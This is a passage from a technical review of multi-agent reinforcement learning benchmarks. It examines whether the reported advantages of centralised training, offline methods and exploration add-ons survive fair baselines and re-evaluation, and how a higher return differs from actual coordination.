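Formanek and colleagues trained simple offline baselines, which learn only from recorded episodes, on 47 datasets that earlier papers had used, with ten seeds each. On 35 of the datasets, their best baseline matched or beat the best published score.

On the StarCraft datasets, the baselines were behaviour cloning and IQL with CQL's conservative penalty, neither of which uses joint information. On the datasets with continuous actions, they were MADDPG with CQL and independent DDPG with a term for imitating the data, which required changing one line of the independent DDPG code. MADDPG with CQL had also appeared in several of the earlier papers, but with poor scores. This is fairly direct evidence that weak baselines had inflated some of the published gains.

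Formanek and colleagues copied the rival methods' scores from the original papers because much of the rival code was missing or broken, and they used each paper's own data and version of the environment. Copying the scores is fair to the rivals in one respect, since researchers have every reason to publish good results for their own methods. But the two sides still ran different code, and the rival methods might also have improved with a careful reimplementation. The study shows that the published leads are unreliable, but it does not establish which method would win if one group implemented them all.

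The count of 35 also includes ties. The rival papers used five seeds, and a test comparing ten runs with five has 80% power only for differences of about 1.7 standard deviations or more. Some of the ties may therefore be real losses that the test failed to detect. Reporting the better of two baselines on each dataset helps the baselines a little, although the published score is also the best of several.

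Offline results provide little evidence about how agents learn to cooperate, because if the recorded team already works well together, an agent can do its part by copying the recorded agent in the same role.

### Newer methods on unfamiliar tasks

Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, asked whether methods that lead on StarCraft and Google Research Football also lead elsewhere. They ran 11 algorithms with five seeds on 21 tasks that have no opposing team, including larger Foraging grids, harder warehouses, Overcooked kitchens and games with image observations. Within each task, every algorithm had the same number of environment steps.

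Four of the methods add an exploration reward or goal to an older algorithm, so we can compare each method with the algorithm it builds on. The next table counts the tasks on which each method's published mean return was higher or lower than that of the older algorithm, whether or not the difference was significant.

| Method | What it adds | Base | Higher | Lower | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
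| EOI | Reward for individual behaviour | MAA2C | 3 | 17 | 1 |
| EMC | Reward for curiosity | QPLEX | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| MASER | Automatically chosen subgoals | QMIX | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| CDS | Reward for diversity, with shared experience | QPLEX | 8 | 9 | 4 |

EMC has no results for two tasks. Some of its losses are large. It scored 0.50 against QPLEX's 0.60 on a 9×9 Foraging grid, but 0 against 0.63 on an 8×8 grid. EOI's losses to MAA2C are the most consistent. On the largest Foraging grid, with seven agents, EOI scored 0.04 and MAA2C scored 0.71.

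The re-evaluation does not show that the original StarCraft and football results were wrong. The newer methods ran with settings from their original papers, and tuning them on these tasks might have improved their results, although Papadopoulos and colleagues mention preliminary tests in which tuning made no significant difference. A component may also suit the tasks it was designed on and few others, which is a different problem from a weak baseline.

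Some newer methods outscored MAPPO in the warehouse. With four robots in the small layout, MAPPO scored 4.14 and HAPPO, a variant that updates the agents one after another, scored 9.69. In the tiny layout, MAPPO scored 17.1, HAPPO 24.07 and CDS 27.37. But CDS took about three days per warehouse run and MAPPO took 12 hours, so CDS might not lead if both had the same computing time. HAPPO failed completely on six of the seven Foraging tasks.

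None of the 11 algorithms is an independent learner. The results are informative about progress among centralised methods, but they do not show whether any of these methods gains from centralisation.

### SAC, MAAC and games with mixed motives

Kim and colleagues reported in 2020 that SAC achieved higher returns with a centralised critic than with a local one. In Bettini and colleagues' robot tasks, SAC, DDPG and PPO all did better overall with a centralised critic. The agreement between algorithms is encouraging, but with three seeds per task it is not strong evidence. If the choice of critic made no difference, all three would still do better with the centralised one by chance one time in eight.

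Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, found that the result of comparing independent and centralised methods depends on the type of game. Their 20 environments model business relationships in which partners both cooperate and compete. They trained 16 algorithms with seven seeds, and later increased the number of seeds to about ten. The table compares the best centralised method with independent SAC, which was the best independent learner in every type of game. In this comparison, each agent's reward combines its own payoff with a share of its partners' payoffs.

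| Type of game | Best centralised method | Lead of independent SAC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | QMIX | −4.8% | −6.7% to −2.8% |
| Trust | COMA | 7.7% | 2.8% to 13.1% |
| Collective action | SAC with centralised critic | 11.8% | 6.6% to 19.4% |
| Reciprocity | COMA | −2.9% | −6.8% to 1.5% |

Independent SAC leads in two types of game and trails in one, and the result for reciprocity is unclear. Only the collective-action row compares two versions of the same algorithm, and the local critic did better than the centralised one. This comparison is imperfect because the averages exclude 14 centralised-critic runs that broke down numerically.

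The ranking also depends on how the reward is shared. In a game modelled on Apple's app store, the best independent learner led by 8.1% when each agent received only its own payoff. When agents also received part of their partners' payoffs, the best centralised method led by 1.7%, and with a fully shared reward it led by 3.5%. Switching from private to partly shared rewards changed the leader in 11 of the 20 environments. Pant and Yu suggest that centralised critics perform poorly when the agents' own actions keep changing the relationship between them, as in games about trust, but they did not test this explanation separately.

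No one appears to have independently re-evaluated MAAC, Iqbal and Sha's attention method. The benchmarks by Papoudakis et al., Bettini et al. and Papadopoulos et al. do not include it. Its reported lead over other centralised methods therefore still rests on the original experiments, and no one seems to have compared it with independent SAC.

### Why a higher return does not show coordination

Papers often describe a higher return as better coordination. Atif and Atif measured the two separately in their study of predators and prey. One of their measures asks whether a pair of predators achieves more than its members would achieve separately. Let $c(X,Y)$ be the number of captures per step when predators $X$ and $Y$ hunt together, let $A$ and $B$ be the trained predators, and let $R$ be one that moves at random. The pair's surplus is

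$$\Delta = \big[c(A,B)-c(R,R)\big]-\big[c(A,R)-c(R,R)\big]-\big[c(R,B)-c(R,R)\big]$$

Suppose two random predators make 0.02 captures per step, a pair with either predator trained makes 0.05, and the trained pair makes 0.08. The surplus is $0.06-0.03-0.03=0$. The trained pair catches four times as many prey as the random pair, but training each predator adds 0.03 captures per step whether its partner is trained or random.

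Atif and Atif counted a team as coordinated only if it had a positive surplus and its predators caught prey together, or approached from opposite sides, more often than random predators did. On the small grid, trained predators caught prey together more often than random ones in 20 of 24 combinations of training methods and physical limits. But they approached from opposite sides less often in 21 of the 24, and only two combinations had a clear surplus. Two predators that each run for the nearest prey without coordinating would produce the same pattern.

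Both teams that coordinated consisted of independent learners, and their coordination disappeared when the predators stopped making occasional random moves. Centrally trained predators caught prey together less often than independent ones in all 12 comparisons. On the larger grid, neither kind coordinated. Atif and Atif had predicted in advance that central learning would increase coordination, and the results did not support this.

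Central learning clearly succeeded only when predators acted on the best joint action, and even then it did not meet the study's definition of cooperation. Those predators had a surplus and flanked more often, but they caught prey together no more often than random predators did.

A single measure of coordination can also mislead. On the larger grid, the rule for breaking ties decided which method won and also made the predators look coordinated. In all 12 combinations of method and setting, one predator's move revealed more about the other's when all agents took the first of several equally valued actions than when they chose at random. This happened because both predators tended to move right, not because they were coordinating.

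This is good evidence against equating return with coordination, but more limited evidence against central learning, because one predator can capture prey alone in this task. The central learners also received the team's summed reward, while each independent learner received its own. Central training lengthened the hunt by 7.6 steps at equal speed on the small grid, and the summed reward accounts for 3.3 of those steps.

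In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) found a similar gap between return and coordination with other methods. In their test environment, agents choose among jobs scattered over a map. If several choose the same job, the nearest agent keeps it and the others lose a step. Teams with nearly identical returns differed substantially in how they coordinated. Penalising these conflicts during training changed the agents' behaviour but hardly changed their return, perhaps because a lost step matters little when agents spend most of their time travelling. The researchers also warn that few conflicts can mean the agents are doing very little, so their measures complement the return rather than replace it.

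### Weak baselines or hidden information

The table sorts the main claims by how they fared.

| Reported gain | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX over IQL | Survived in particle tasks and StarCraft | Higher return on 8 of 9 tasks |
| Centralised critic over local critic | Survived in one warehouse, shrank elsewhere | Gain for both A2C and PPO only in Small 4p |
| MADDPG over independent learners in Speaker-Listener | Shrank | Newer independent learners usually succeed |
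| MADDPG over independent learners in general | Reversed for discrete actions | Behind IQL on 16 of 19 tasks |
| Offline methods over simple baselines | Mostly gone | Matched or beaten on 35 of 47 datasets |
| EOI over standard methods | Reversed on new tasks | Behind MAA2C on 17 of 21 tasks |
| Centralised critic for SAC | Mixed | Ahead on robot tasks, behind in collective-action games |
| MAAC over its rivals | Untested | No later comparison |

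Most of the reported gains may have been artefacts of weak baselines. The offline results support this reading, as does the fact that QMIX overtook its supposed successors after Hu and colleagues retuned it. Weak baselines explain large leads between methods that differ in code, tuning and base algorithm, but they cannot explain why two algorithms in shared code both gained from a centralised critic in Small 4p.

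On the other reading, centralised training does help when agents see little and have to coordinate closely. The four-robot warehouses fit this well, as does MAPPO's lead in five-player Hanabi. Space Invaders does not, because MAPPO led there even though the players barely needed to cooperate. One Foraging task limits the agents' view and requires them to lift food together, yet neither pair of methods differed significantly on it. This is weak counter-evidence, because IA2C and MAA2C both reached the maximum return.

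This reading is also hard to test with popular benchmarks, because a task can hide information that agents do not need. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained independent PPO and MAPPO in 37 scenarios, with and without memory. If the current observation leaves out information an agent needs, remembering earlier observations should help. Memory was necessary for high returns in only 43% of the scenarios.

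Their results also suggest an explanation for Spread. Memory raised MAPPO's return in that task by 2.5, a significant gain, even though Papoudakis and colleagues class the task as fully observable. An agent that sees every position still does not know which landmark its teammates are heading for. If hidden information includes teammates' intentions, MAA2C's gain in Spread fits the second reading after all. But a definition that broad could explain almost any result.

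Weak baselines probably account for most of the large gains that disappeared. Hidden information is a plausible explanation for the smaller gains that remain, but researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and the evidence for it comes from a handful of tasks. A better test would vary how much agents see, and how much they need each other, within a single task. Atif and Atif have programmed a version of their hunt in which every capture requires two predators, but have not run it.
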